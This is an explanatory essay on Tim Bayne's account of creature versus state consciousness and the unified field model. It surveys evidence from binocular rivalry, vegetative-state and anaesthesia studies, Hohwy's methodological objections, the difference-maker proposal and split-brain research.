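# Tim Bayne on conscious creatures and conscious states

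## Two questions about consciousness and how Bayne relates them

Scientists who study consciousness ask two questions that are easily confused. The first is what makes a creature conscious at all, rather than comatose or anaesthetised. The second is why a creature that is already conscious has one experience rather than another, such as seeing a face rather than a house. The philosopher Tim Bayne (2007) argued in *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* that brain research had concentrated on particular experiences because of a mistaken picture of how experience is structured. Bayne prefers the view that a person's experience at any moment is a single field, not a sum of separately conscious parts. If so, a science of consciousness has to explain the field as well as what appears in it.

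Bayne is professor of philosophy at Monash University in Melbourne and co-directs the Brain, Mind & Consciousness program at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Much of his work concerns the structure of consciousness, and more recently he has worked on how to measure it.

### What the terms mean

Both questions are about phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with hearing a siren or smelling fresh coffee. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bayne uses "creature consciousness" to mean a creature's being phenomenally conscious at all, and "state consciousness" to mean its being conscious in some particular way, such as seeing red or feeling pain.

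Many philosophers take creature consciousness to be a property of creatures and state consciousness to be a property of mental states, as the names suggest. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, define state consciousness as a property that some perceptions and thoughts have and others lack. Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro make the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*.

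A red ball is coloured by being red. Philosophers call a general property like being coloured a determinable, and the specific ways of having it, like being red, its determinates. Bayne thinks creature consciousness is better understood as a determinable. On his view, its determinates include seeing red, feeling pain and hearing a siren, which are all properties of the creature.

Bayne offers little argument for this comparison, but it has important consequences. Nothing can be coloured without being some particular colour, so if the comparison holds, no creature can be conscious without having some particular experience. The comparison doesn't settle which explains the other. A creature may count as conscious simply because it is having experiences, or it may be able to have those experiences only because something has already made it conscious.

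Rosenthal and Carruthers use "creature consciousness" to mean being awake, which is easy to confuse with Bayne's use of the term. Two cases show the difference. Someone in the middle of a vivid dream is asleep, and so lacks creature consciousness in Rosenthal's sense, yet there is certainly something it is like to be the dreamer. A patient in a vegetative state is awake but "arguably" has no experience at all. The qualification is Bayne's, and it is needed because some of these patients may be conscious. Hohwy (2009), in *The neural correlates of consciousness*, adds the epileptic absence seizure, in which a person is awake but unconscious.

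Most of this is a difference over words. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry granted that some people take calling a creature "conscious" to mean that there is something it is like to be that creature. But the choice of meaning affects what one can coherently say about an animal. Rosenthal and Weisberg allow that a frog might be conscious, meaning awake and responsive, without ever having a conscious mental state. That frog would not be conscious in Bayne's sense.

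### Building blocks and unified fields

Bayne takes two rival accounts of the structure of experience from the philosopher John Searle. In *Consciousness*, Searle (2000) says that most neuroscientists tacitly accept a building block model. They suppose that a conscious field consists of parts, such as the look of something red, the taste of coffee and the feel of wind from the window, and that explaining how the brain makes one part conscious will be the key to explaining the rest. In Searle's alternative, the unified field model, the brain produces one field of experience, and perceiving something changes the form of that field. Searle asks the reader to imagine waking in a dark room with hardly any sensation beyond the pressure of the bed. Switching on the light modifies the consciousness that was already there rather than adding a separate piece of visual consciousness.

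Searle also drew a prediction from the building block model. If an unconscious patient's brain is otherwise in working order, triggering the activity that underlies the experience of red should make the patient suddenly experience red and nothing else. Searle did not believe this would happen, though he allowed that research might prove him wrong. Bayne agrees that reasoning alone cannot settle the matter.

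Bayne keeps Searle's names for the models but uses them only for accounts of the structure of consciousness, whereas Searle also applies them to styles of research. Bayne calls a study state-based if it compares one experience with another in a subject who is conscious throughout, and creature-based if it compares being conscious with not being conscious. (Hohwy writes "content-based" where Bayne writes "state-based", and "state-based" where Bayne writes "creature-based".) Because Bayne separates structure from method, he can accept a unified field and still reject Searle's verdict that anyone looking for the neural correlate of vision is "barking up the wrong tree".

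Bayne also accepts that there are individual experiences. The philosopher Michael Tye, whose view resembles the field model, denies this and holds that there is only one total experience. Bayne thinks this is an overreaction and compares experience to belief. Even if a person strictly speaking has a single rich belief-state, we can still talk about their belief that dogs are mammals as an abstraction from that state. We can talk about the experience of smelling coffee in the same way. The field theorist only has to deny that this experience is an independent unit of consciousness.

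Bayne states the disagreement exactly by using the idea of a neural correlate, the least neural activity that suffices for a given experience. On the building block model, the correlates of the experiences a person has at one moment have no parts in common. On the unified field model, they all share a component, which reflects the activity of the field. A small example using sets, which Bayne does not use, makes this easier to see. Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a man in front of a house and sees both the face and the house. Let F be activity specific to faces, H activity specific to houses, and T some further activity that is present whenever the person has any experience.

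| | Correlate of seeing the face | Correlate of seeing the house | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified field model | {F, T} | {H, T} | {T} |
| Building block model | {F} | {H} | none |

An experimenter who compares seeing a face with seeing a house will find F and H whichever model is true, but will not find T, because T is present in both cases.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne later make a related point about the correlate of being conscious at all, in *Explanation in the science of consciousness* (2020). The neuroscientist Christof Koch and his co-authors had identified that correlate with the union of the correlates of all possible contents, which in the example would be {F, H, T}. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne call this a mistake. A person can clearly be conscious without seeing a house. They say that if there is any such connection, it is more likely to involve the intersection of the correlates,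 here {T}.

### Cause or constituent

The field model does not follow from the fact that every experience depends on T. If T only switches F and H on, it is a cause of experience but not part of what makes it up. F alone would then be the correlate of seeing the face, and H alone the correlate of seeing the house. This is consistent with the building block model, even though destroying T would end all experience. For the field model to be true, T must be a constituent that makes up the experience together with F. Klein and colleagues compare such a constituent to the oxygen in the air when somebody strikes a match, which does not strike the match but contributes to the flame along with the striking.

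A thought experiment illustrates the difference: an experimenter keeps the brain's face area alive in a bottle and stimulates it with an electrode. If T were only a switch, the electrode could replace it, and the stimulated tissue ought to produce an experience of a face. Bayne presumes there would be no experience. That seems right to most people, but it is an intuition, and a building block theorist could reject it or say that the tissue lacks something other than T. Bayne concedes in a note that the two positions are hard to separate when they are framed in terms of correlates. A cause that is always active when experience occurs correlates with it just as well as a constituent does.

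This also makes it hard to say which scientists hold which model. The clearest building block theorists are Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels, who think that each stage of visual processing has its own conscious correlate, a "micro-consciousness", and that binding joins experiences that are already conscious. (Searle asks who is supposed to experience all these micro-consciousnesses.) Nancy Kanwisher proposed that the correlate of awareness of a visual attribute lies in the structure that analyses it. A field theorist can agree if she means that the correlate includes that structure. Bayne suspects she means that the correlate is that structure alone, which would make her a building block theorist like Zeki and Bartels, though she did not claim to have ruled out a single awareness system.

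Searle treats Francis Crick and Koch as typical building block theorists too, because they set out to explain vision first, but Bayne is less sure. Crick and Koch set aside what they call "enabling factors", such as activity in the brain stem, and that phrase is ambiguous. Their view fits the building block model if brain-stem activity merely activates the cortex, but the field model if that activity is part of what makes up an experience. We can't tell from their choice of experiments which they believe.

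Bayne's best example of the field approach is Giulio Tononi's information integration theory, on which content becomes conscious by becoming part of a highly integrated neural process. Searle had seen a mixture of both models in earlier work by Tononi and Gerald Edelman. Bayne says only that one could make a case for including global workspace theorists, such as Bernard Baars, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in the field camp. They hold that content becomes conscious when it enters a kind of shared working memory that planning, speech and other high-level systems can draw on. Bayne does not adopt the workspace theory, since he thinks experience requires little high-level cognition.

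### What each model tells researchers to look for

If the building block model is true, there is no particular reason to expect a central system for consciousness as such. Explaining each experience would also explain why the creature is conscious, so Bayne calls the creature's being conscious an "explanatory free-rider". State-based studies then look like the natural method. If the field model is true, a creature has its particular experiences only through changes in its field, so the field most needs explaining, and researchers should compare conscious creatures with unconscious ones.

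Bayne calls this a first pass and then complicates it. State-based studies could not reveal building blocks even if there were any, because they show only what distinguishes one experience from another in a creature that is already conscious. He proposes that T is activity in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and in connected systems in the brain stem. But T and F can apparently both be present without producing an experience. Some conscious patients with brain damage fail to notice an object on one side when there is another object on the other side, even though the visual areas that respond to the unnoticed object are active. Bayne assumes that these patients do not experience the object, but allows that they may experience it and be unable to report it. He concludes that F must interact with T in a loop between cortex and thalamus. State-based studies therefore remain useful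 to a field theorist, because studying when F produces an experience and when it doesn't can help explain how content gets into the field.

### Can a creature be conscious of nothing?

If T were active while F, H and every other region responsible for content were inactive, the field model appears to imply that the field would be empty and the creature would be conscious without being conscious of anything. Many find this incoherent, and Bayne's own comparison with colour strengthens the objection, since nothing is coloured without having a particular colour. Hohwy (2007), in *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, raised the objection against Searle, whose field seems to exist before it has any content. Searle's sleeper in the dark room is not quite an example of an empty field, because the sleeper can still feel the bed. According to Hohwy, Koch does not exclude the possibility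 and mentions meditation as a case where it might arise. Hohwy doubts that such a state exists and thinks it would be extremely difficult to investigate if it did.

Bayne replies that creature consciousness differs from the phenomenal field. Activity in the system underlying the field is not enough to make a creature conscious, because there is nothing it is like to have a field until some content modulates it. Adapting a remark of Kant's, he says that a field without content is empty and content outside a field is blind. The full correlate of every experience therefore has two components, one for its content and one for the field.

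I think this answers the charge of incoherence, but it has a price, which the sets bring out.

T alone does not suffice for being conscious, so T cannot be the neural correlate of creature consciousness. No other single set can be the correlate either, since {F, T} and {H, T} would each suffice. The later suggestion about intersections faces the same difficulty, because the intersection of these two sets is {T}.

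Hohwy avoids the problem by treating creature consciousness and consciousness of a content as one property with two sets of conditions. Solubility is similar. A sugar cube dissolves only if somebody puts it in water and the water is in a normal condition, but the cube has only one kind of solubility. On this view, researchers who vary one set of conditions for consciousness have to hold the other constant.

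## Binocular rivalry and recovery from the vegetative state: what each kind of experiment can show

Binocular rivalry is the standard example of a state-based study. An experimenter shows one picture to a person's left eye and a different one to the right eye, say a face and a house. The person sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. If some brain activity rises and falls with what the person sees, a change in the pictures can't be the reason.

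### What the monkeys reported

The best-known rivalry experiments used monkeys, in which researchers could record from single brain cells. In *Single units and conscious vision* (1998), Logothetis describes how he and David Sheinberg trained monkeys to pull and hold a left-hand lever when they saw a sunburst pattern, and a right-hand lever when they saw another figure, such as a person, an ape or a butterfly. The monkeys also learned to pull neither lever for a blend of pictures, since patches of both sometimes appear during rivalry. They got juice only after completing a whole run, and each run mixed rivalry with stretches that had a known right answer.

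During rivalry itself, the experimenters had no right answer against which to check the monkeys' reports. They trusted the reports partly because their timing matched that of human reports. The lengths of the alternating periods followed the same distribution in both species. Strengthening one picture also had the same odd effect in both. It hardly lengthened the periods in which that picture was visible, but it shortened the periods in which the other one was.

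About 80% of cells in the earliest visual areas of the cortex, V1 and V2, fired in the same way whichever picture the monkey reported, as did about 60% of cells in the intermediate areas V4 and MT. In the inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring region, where cells respond to whole objects, the firing of about 90% of cells changed with the report. A cell that responded to faces, for example, fired when the monkey reported the face and stopped when it reported the sunburst. Logothetis suggested that activity at this stage might be the physical correlate of conscious perception.

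A monkey that pulls a lever to report what it sees is also deciding and acting, so some of its brain activity might reflect the report rather than its perception. A later study, *A new no-report paradigm*, avoided this problem by putting a small jumping spot in each picture and using the spot the eyes followed to infer which picture the subject saw. In six people who also reported by pressing buttons, the method was right 93% of the time on average. The researchers then used it on two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw, and found that face cells in the inferior temporal cortex encoded the suppressed picture as well as the visible one.

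In scans of human brains, signals follow the percept as early as V1, and *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* treats where in the brain the two pictures alternate as an unresolved question. In *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, Yildirim and Schneider (2023) scanned three people and found such signals in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. Earlier recordings from single cells there in alert monkeys had found none.

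Activity that changes when the face gives way to the house distinguishes the two experiences, so it belongs with F and H, wherever in the brain it occurs. Finding such activity in the thalamus therefore does not support Bayne's proposal that T, the component all experiences share, lies there.

The monkeys were conscious throughout, so the comparison can't show what made them conscious. The results therefore give no reason to expect that Bayne's face area in a bottle would produce an experience. Klein and colleagues, whose version of the example has the tissue in a petri dish, say these experiments show only that the activity is enough for someone to see a face if they are awake and conscious and the rest of their brain is intact.

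Brain injury sometimes produces something roughly like the bottle. Giacino, Hirsch and colleagues (2006), in *Functional Neuroimaging Applications for Assessment and Rehabilitation Planning*, describe a case that Menon and colleagues published in 1998. The patient was on the border between the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state, in which people sometimes show signs of awareness. The patient occasionally followed family members with the eyes but did not otherwise respond to anything. Yet photographs of familiar faces activated the face area more than meaningless pictures did.

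The patient's normal response to faces could have come from a face area working without any experience, or the patient could have been consciously seeing faces. Owen, Schiff and Laureys (2016), in *The Assessment of Conscious Awareness in the Vegetative State*, point out that nobody can choose not to recognise a face, so the response may be automatic. The patient later recovered, but that doesn't show which explanation of the earlier scan is right.

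### A patient before and after recovery

Creature-based studies look for what distinguishes being conscious from being unconscious, which rivalry experiments don't examine. Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues (2000), in *Restoration of thalamocortical connectivity after recovery from persistent vegetative state*, measured blood flow in a patient's brain during a vegetative state and again after the patient had recovered consciousness. They also scanned healthy people. According to Hohwy, the subjects received the same stimulation, rapid clicks and electrical pulses to the wrist, whether or not they were conscious.

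The difference was in functional connectivity, meaning how closely activity in one region correlates with activity in another. Connectivity between the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus and the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices was abnormal during the vegetative state but not after recovery. The intralaminar nuclei are not tied to a single sense, which makes them a better candidate for T than the visual relay that Yildirim and Schneider scanned.

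Vegetative patients' brains typically use glucose at 40% to 50% of the normal rate. Giacino and colleagues report that in the few patients scanned both before and after recovery, the overall rate often does not rise much. Activity in some regions and connections seems to matter more for recovery than the brain's total activity.

Even so, the study followed a single patient, and such recoveries involve more than changes in the links to the thalamus. Owen and colleagues note that metabolism also recovers in a wide network of frontal and parietal areas that support attention, memory and language. A before-and-after comparison cannot show which of these changes restored consciousness, or whether some of them resulted from its return.

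Anaesthesia offers a cleaner contrast, because a healthy brain loses consciousness and regains it within hours. Michael Alkire and colleagues used brain imaging to argue that anaesthetics work by "flicking a thalamocortical switch", and White and Alkire later found impaired connectivity between thalamus and cortex in people under general anaesthesia. Bayne takes the anaesthesia and coma research as evidence that the thalamus and associated structures are crucial to being conscious at all. But a field theorist should be wary of the word "switch", because a switch could cause consciousness without being part of what consciousness consists in.

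### Hohwy's objections to both methods

Hohwy thinks that neither method can succeed on its own. He criticizes state-based studies, which he calls "content-based", with an analogy. Suppose researchers want to know what it is for a mouse to have a certain cancer, and they expose some mice to a suspect chemical but not others. If all the mice had cancer to begin with, the researchers can't find out by comparing the two groups, even if the exposed mice get worse.

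A defender of rivalry studies could answer that they assume the creature is conscious in order to investigate a different property, whether a content is conscious. Hohwy therefore changes the example so that all the mice start with type A cancer, and those exposed to the chemical develop type B. The chemical may still cause type B only in mice that already have type A. Similarly, activity in the face area may make someone consciously see a face only because that person was already conscious.

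Hohwy thinks rivalry can reveal how the brain selects one content rather than another for consciousness. This is a real question, but it differs from what it is for the selected content to be conscious. He compares this to a prestigious school, whose admission criteria don't tell you what it is like to be a student there. He adds that researchers with no interest in experience could run the same experiment just to learn which picture wins the competition for high-level processing. The no-report method makes this easier to imagine, since the monkeys only moved their eyes.

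Bayne had said that state-based studies could at best reveal the correlates of the contents of consciousness. Hohwy's conclusion is harsher, because a correlate of selection may play no part in making the content conscious.

Creature-based studies (Hohwy's "state-based" ones) face a dilemma. Laureys and colleagues used the same clicks and pulses before and after recovery, but a conscious person does more with a pulse to the wrist than an unconscious one does, and might, for instance, start planning how to avoid the next one. Some of the activity that appears after recovery therefore probably reflects this extra processing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the activity that underlies consciousness itself.

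The obvious remedy is to find unconscious people whose brains process the stimuli almost as fully as a conscious person's would. Hohwy suggests people who are sleepwalking or having absence seizures. But the more closely the processing matches, the less reason we have to think these people are unconscious, since we normally take such processing as a sign of consciousness.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. Activity in her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movement, closely resembled that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction, and Owen's team concluded that she was conscious. If other vegetative patients are like her, the one that Laureys and colleagues scanned may also have been conscious, in which case their study compared two conscious conditions.

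Hohwy mentions a possible solution, which is that Owen's patient may have been unusual in having the normal links between thalamus and cortex. If so, patients without those links should not show the tennis response, and researchers could test this.

The tennis response is harder to interpret. Owen argued that it was voluntary, because it lasted about 30 seconds at a time and changed when the instructions did, whereas automatic responses are brief. Hohwy finds this persuasive but thinks it shifts the topic from consciousness to voluntary action. Comparing patients who respond with patients who don't would find the correlate of voluntary action, and some of those who don't respond may still have experiences. One could instead argue that the patient was conscious because the patient's brain activity matched that of people who were consciously imagining tennis. That argument assumes the activity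 is enough for a conscious experience, which state-based studies can't establish.

Hohwy wants experiments that vary both what a subject is conscious of and whether the subject is conscious. He doesn't think that running each kind of study separately and adding up the results would solve the problem. For example, other researchers have since suggested showing a different picture to each of a subject's eyes while an anaesthetic takes effect.

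### When the content is active and nothing is seen

Visual extinction gives a separate reason not to add the results together. Patients with this condition can see an object on one side when it appears alone, but miss it when there is another object on the other side. When they miss it, F and T both seem to be active, yet they report seeing nothing there.

Geraint Rees and colleagues found that whether people noticed the object correlated with activity in frontal and parietal systems for attention and working memory. This seems to support the global workspace theory. Bayne rejects that theory, partly because there is no reason to deny that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex are conscious, even though they struggle to form coherent plans.

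Bayne also appeals to children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cerebral cortex. Doctors commonly classify them as vegetative, but Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that their behaviour suggests they are conscious. One child, for example, expressed joy about a baby brother. If these children are conscious, consciousness can't depend on a prefrontal cortex.

Bayne instead proposes a loop between cortex and thalamus, in which the cortical part determines which experience it is and the thalamic part joins that experience to everything else the person is experiencing. In extinction, activity from the neglected object presumably never enters the loop.

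But Merker's children are also a problem for the loop, because a child with almost no cortex has little with which to form a loop between cortex and thalamus. They don't refute Bayne, who claims only that cortical activity has to join the loop to contribute to experience. He also allows that structures below the cortex may supply some contents, especially emotions and bodily sensations. Still, if the children are conscious, the loop explains how the cortex contributes to experience, and something else has to explain why a creature is conscious at all. Hohwy notes that Merker's evidence points to the brain stem.

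The study by Laureys and colleagues does little to help us choose between the loop and the workspace. It found links from the thalamus to the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, and a workspace theorist would expect exactly these regions to matter. Experiments on pain raise the same difficulty. In all 15 vegetative patients described by Giacino and colleagues, strong electrical stimulation of the wrist activated the thalamus and the primary sensory cortex, but not the higher areas that responded in healthy people. They take this as evidence that the patients felt no pain. If they are right, activity in thalamus and cortex together is not enough, as Bayne says, but what is missing could be either the loop or the wider network.

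### Is the thalamus a cause or a constituent?

Recovery and anaesthesia show that the thalamus changes along with consciousness. Changing the thalamus and observing the effect would provide stronger evidence. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues used implanted electrodes to stimulate the central thalamus of a man who had been minimally conscious for six years, and he developed behaviour that suggested fuller consciousness. He was already conscious some of the time, though, so the treatment didn't take him from having no experience to having some.

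In a more recent case, Jang, Seo and Lee (2020), in *Increased thalamocortical connectivity to the medial prefrontal cortex*, followed a 48-year-old man who was in a vegetative state five weeks after a haemorrhage damaged his right thalamus. Using a scan that traces nerve fibres, they found that connections from the thalamus to the medial prefrontal cortex increased as he recovered. Like Laureys's patient, he is a single case. He was also receiving drugs and two kinds of brain stimulation, one of which targeted the prefrontal lobe.

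None of this shows whether the thalamus is a cause of consciousness or a constituent of it, because a thalamus that only switched the cortex on would give the same results. One way to test this would be to silence the thalamus while something else kept the cortex working exactly as before. If the person went on seeing the face, the thalamus would have been only a cause. If the experience stopped at once, that would favour the field model. But the thalamus and cortex constantly drive each other, so it's hard to see how anyone could change one without changing the other.

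### From correlates to difference-makers

By 2020 Bayne and Hohwy had come to think that the search for neural correlates was itself part of the problem. With Colin Klein, they argue that searching for them means assuming a picture of consciousness they name after the Lite-Brite, a children's toy in which coloured pegs fit into a box with a light inside.

Klein and colleagues find three assumptions in this picture. Autonomy is the assumption that whether some brain activity produces an experience doesn't depend on what else the person is experiencing, just as a red peg stays red whatever surrounds it. Uniqueness is the assumption that each type of experience depends on one neural element, as each spot of colour depends on one peg. Uniformity is the assumption that changes to a person's overall condition, such as falling asleep and dreaming, affect all experiences alike and leave each tied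 to the same brain activity, as dimming the bulb dims every peg.

The authors think the brain is unlikely to be so simple. They imagine someone who feels suffocating paranoia only when under the influence of marijuana and believing that the police are at the door. Neither the belief nor the drug produces the feeling alone, so Autonomy and Uniformity both fail. Uniqueness would fail if activity in one region made the difference between seeing a face and a house, while activity in another made the difference between seeing a face and an arm.

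Klein and colleagues compare the Lite-Brite to Searle's building block model. But the toy has one bulb behind all its pegs, so it also looks rather like the simplest version of the field model, with T as the bulb and F and H as pegs. Bayne had already moved away from that version in 2007, when he required an interaction between T and F to account for extinction. In the later paper, interaction is the normal case.

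The authors suggest that the correlate of being conscious at all is more like the intersection of the correlates of particular experiences than their union. This works only if experiences share a component, because otherwise the intersection would be empty, as it would be on the building block model. The authors accept that different accounts of the structure of consciousness imply different relations between the two kinds of correlate, and prefer not to build any of these accounts into the method.

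They propose that researchers look for difference-makers instead. A brain region is a difference-maker for an experience if changing its activity would change the experience. Such claims always involve a contrast. For example, one pattern of activity rather than another makes someone see a face rather than a house. In their fever example, the influenza virus may explain why someone has a fever rather than none, while the person's immune system explains why it is severe rather than mild.

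Rivalry experiments look for what makes a conscious animal see one picture rather than another, and studies of coma and anaesthesia look for what makes a creature conscious rather than unconscious. If researchers describe their aims this way, they no longer claim more than the experiments can show, because neither kind of experiment has to find brain activity that would be enough for experience on its own. Hohwy's dilemma remains, since researchers still need to know which patients are unconscious before they can compare them with conscious ones.

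The proposal also leaves the question about the thalamus open. Klein and colleagues count both causes and constituents as difference-makers. Even a well-lit banana is a difference-maker for the experience of yellow, though not a very informative one. They leave a later theory to explain why the difference-makers matter as they do. In 2007 Bayne had defended the unified field and wanted research to reflect it. The 2020 paper still counts against building blocks, but in it they seek a method that would work whichever account of the structure of consciousness is true.

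## Split brains and waking from sleep: the evidence for a single field of experience

Bayne's 2007 case for the unified field rests on broad features of experience that most people would grant, not on brain scans. We have our experiences together, we usually lose and regain them together, and a condition such as dreaming changes the whole of our experience. Bayne argues that a single field explains each feature more simply than building blocks do. These arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so their strength depends on how poorly building blocks explain the same features.

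### Experiences had together

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, describe someone who sees a red book and a green tree while hearing birds sing and feeling a sharp pain in the shoulder. These are distinct experiences, because the person could have seen the book without hearing the birds. But there is something it is like to have them all at once. Bayne calls this phenomenal unity and describes the separate experiences as parts of one total experience.

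On the field model, the unity of experience needs no further explanation, since whatever makes a content conscious also puts it in the same field as the rest. A building block theorist could deny that experience is unified. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that the mind's unity is only apparent. Bayne thinks this view faces a serious difficulty, because anyone who denies unity has to explain why experience seems unified and how we can make combined use of what we see, hear and feel. The second is easier to explain than the first, because a brain could pool information from separate experiences without producing any experience of having them together.

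Bayne thinks a building block theorist would do better to accept that consciousness is unified and propose a process, which he calls phenomenal binding, that joins separate experiences. Zeki and Bartels seem to have something like this in mind. But brain processes sometimes break down. If binding failed while the mechanisms behind each experience kept working, a patient would have "orphaned" experiences that belonged to no total experience, and Bayne knows of no such patient.

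People with apperceptive agnosia can see the parts of a cup but can't see them as the parts of one cup. Bayne doesn't count this as an exception to the single field, because they still experience the parts together. They have lost representational binding, which combines features and parts into objects. Field theorists have to explain this kind of binding too, and Bayne says, against Searle, that a single field does not explain it.

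It's hard to know how much the absence of orphans proves, because it isn't clear how anyone would detect one. Patients tell us about their experiences by speaking or pointing, and an experience cut off from all the others might never influence either. If Ned Block is right that patients with visual extinction see the object they fail to report, their experience of it could be an orphan, or it could be part of their total experience but unavailable for report.

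### The key-ring experiment

Bayne thinks the best case for disunity in human beings comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of centre and controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what the person sees to the right and controls the right hand and, usually, speech.

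In one experiment, a patient looks at the word "key-ring", placed so that "key" falls on the left and "ring" on the right. When asked what the word was, the patient typically says "ring". Yet when using the left hand, the patient may pick out a picture of a key and pass over pictures of a ring and a key-ring. On the standard interpretation, the patient has two streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere.

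Bayne is suspicious of the claim that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, partly because they behave in everyday life like people with a single perspective. Michael Tye suggested that their consciousness divides only during experiments. Bayne objects that Tye would have to explain how an experiment could split a stream of consciousness and how the stream could rejoin afterwards.

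Bayne prefers the switch model, which he takes from the work of Jerre Levy. On this model the patient has one field of experience, which draws on whichever hemisphere is more active. The patient says "ring" when the left hemisphere supplies the field's contents, and chooses the key when the right hemisphere does. Bayne describes the patient as having only half of a conscious mind at a time. The arrangement causes little trouble in daily life because activity moves between the hemispheres as needed. He defended the model at length in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008).

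Bayne's 2010 book, *The Unity of Consciousness*, defends the thesis that all of a subject's simultaneous experiences must belong to a single total experience, according to Closer to Truth's overview of his work, *Bayne's Unified, Multidimensional Consciousness*. Bayne treats the subject as the whole animal, so two simultaneous streams of consciousness in one patient would refute the thesis. If he instead counted one subject for every stream, nothing could refute it, and a critic, Duindam, has objected that the thesis is trivial unless Bayne says more about what a subject is. Elizabeth Schechter argued in 2018 that a split-brain patient contains two subjects, in which case each could have a unified experience even though the animal as a whole would not.

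Bayne's 2007 argument doesn't depend on a claim as strong as the unity thesis. He concedes that some patients may sometimes have two streams, but denies that this would support the building block model, because nobody thinks that ordinary experience consists of exactly two blocks, one per hemisphere. This seems right, since each stream would still contain many experiences had together. The surgery would have turned one field into two rather than exposing the parts it was made from.

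Two streams of consciousness in split-brain patients would be harder to reconcile with Bayne's proposal that a loop through the thalamus joins experiences together. The surgery leaves structures below the cortex intact, so we might expect the experiences to stay joined. Bayne could answer that the thalamus has a left and a right half, and that each may form a loop with its own hemisphere.

### One perceiver or two?

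In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested the standard interpretation with two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum had been completely cut. They showed stimuli in different parts of the visual field and had the patients respond with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. If each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness, the patients should do badly when responding to stimuli on the left with the right hand or in words.

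The patients could not compare stimuli on opposite sides of the visual field, which is the usual finding. But they noticed stimuli anywhere in the field, and identified and located them well above chance, whichever way they responded. This was also true when they were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign that they had consciously seen the stimulus. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery splits perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

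*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by both sides of the dispute, suggests comparing split-brain experience to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of step. This would fit the field model better than the switch model. When a patient correctly names something on the left, the right hemisphere has seen it and the left hemisphere has to name it, which is hard to explain if only one hemisphere contributes to experience at a time.

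However, Pinto's group asked whether all of a patient's experiences belong to one subject. Phenomenal unity also requires the subject to have those experiences together. One person could conceivably see the left and right halves of a scene without experiencing them together. The patients' failure to compare the two sides doesn't show that their experience is divided in this way, because it could be a failure of representational binding, as in agnosia.

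Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, doubt that the results show even a single subject. They point out that either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing tasks, and that pathways below the cortex may carry rough information about location. One hemisphere may also cue the other, for instance through tiny eye or face movements. In an older study, a patient known as LB correctly named numbers from 2 to 9 flashed on the left, but took longer for larger numbers. LB admitted to counting silently until one number "stood out". Pinto's group had not reported reaction times for its spoken-answer experiments, so Volz and colleagues could not tell whether something similar had happened. They also describe the results differently, saying that the patient could report a stimulus's location across hemispheres but not its identity.

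Volz and colleagues think there are two streams of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which split-brain patients had to find a target among other items. The patients searched about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, whereas people with intact brains were no faster. The hemispheres evidently searched in parallel. But as de Haan and colleagues note, many unconscious processes also run in parallel in a healthy brain. A defender of the switch model could therefore accept the result but say that only one of the searches was conscious at any moment.

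The 2020 review, whose co-authors include Bayne, Schechter, Pinto and Volz, concludes that the evidence cannot settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious perspective or two. It proposes asking a patient to choose among four options by imagining something different for each, then using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Two independent agents would be unlikely to keep choosing the same option.

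The review also raises the possibility that two agents share some experiences but not others. This partial unity would be a bigger problem for the field model than two complete streams would be, because if the same pain could belong to two streams with different visual experiences, the pain would start to look like a separate unit of experience.

Tests of newer patients have strengthened the classic picture of split-brain behaviour. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. One of the three, TJ, correctly located all 26 touches when she responded with the touched hand, but only 4 of 30 when she had to indicate the matching place on the other hand. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing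 there. BT had no such difficulties. Most of the tests involved only a few trials, and the experimenters stopped some early to spare the patients frustration.

At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller, one of Bekir's co-authors, reported that some of the new patients had also done a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, who had worked with Pinto, still defended the earlier findings, but more cautiously. In 2017 the group had written that cutting the connections "does not create" two perceivers, whereas de Haan wrote in his 2026 abstract that it "does not necessarily create" them.

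Christof Koch argued at the same symposium that the new cases support integrated information theory, which predicts that one mind becomes two once the surgeon has cut enough fibres. The results fit both that prediction and the switch model. If answering a question in words brings TJ's left hemisphere into the field of experience, she will feel nothing in her left hand at that moment, whether or not her right hemisphere has a second stream.

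### Waking up all at once

Bayne's second argument is that consciousness is holistic in several ways. He sets aside one kind of holism, in which some experiences are possible only alongside others. A bodily sensation may depend on a sense of one's whole body, for example, but he thinks such cases are rare, since a toothache could occur alongside almost anything else.

Bayne puts more weight on how consciousness begins and ends. When someone wakes from a dreamless sleep, consciousness may dawn gradually, but he says "it dawns gradually over the whole", rather than sight returning first, then hearing, then emotion. A field theorist can explain this by saying that all the experiences return because the field returns.

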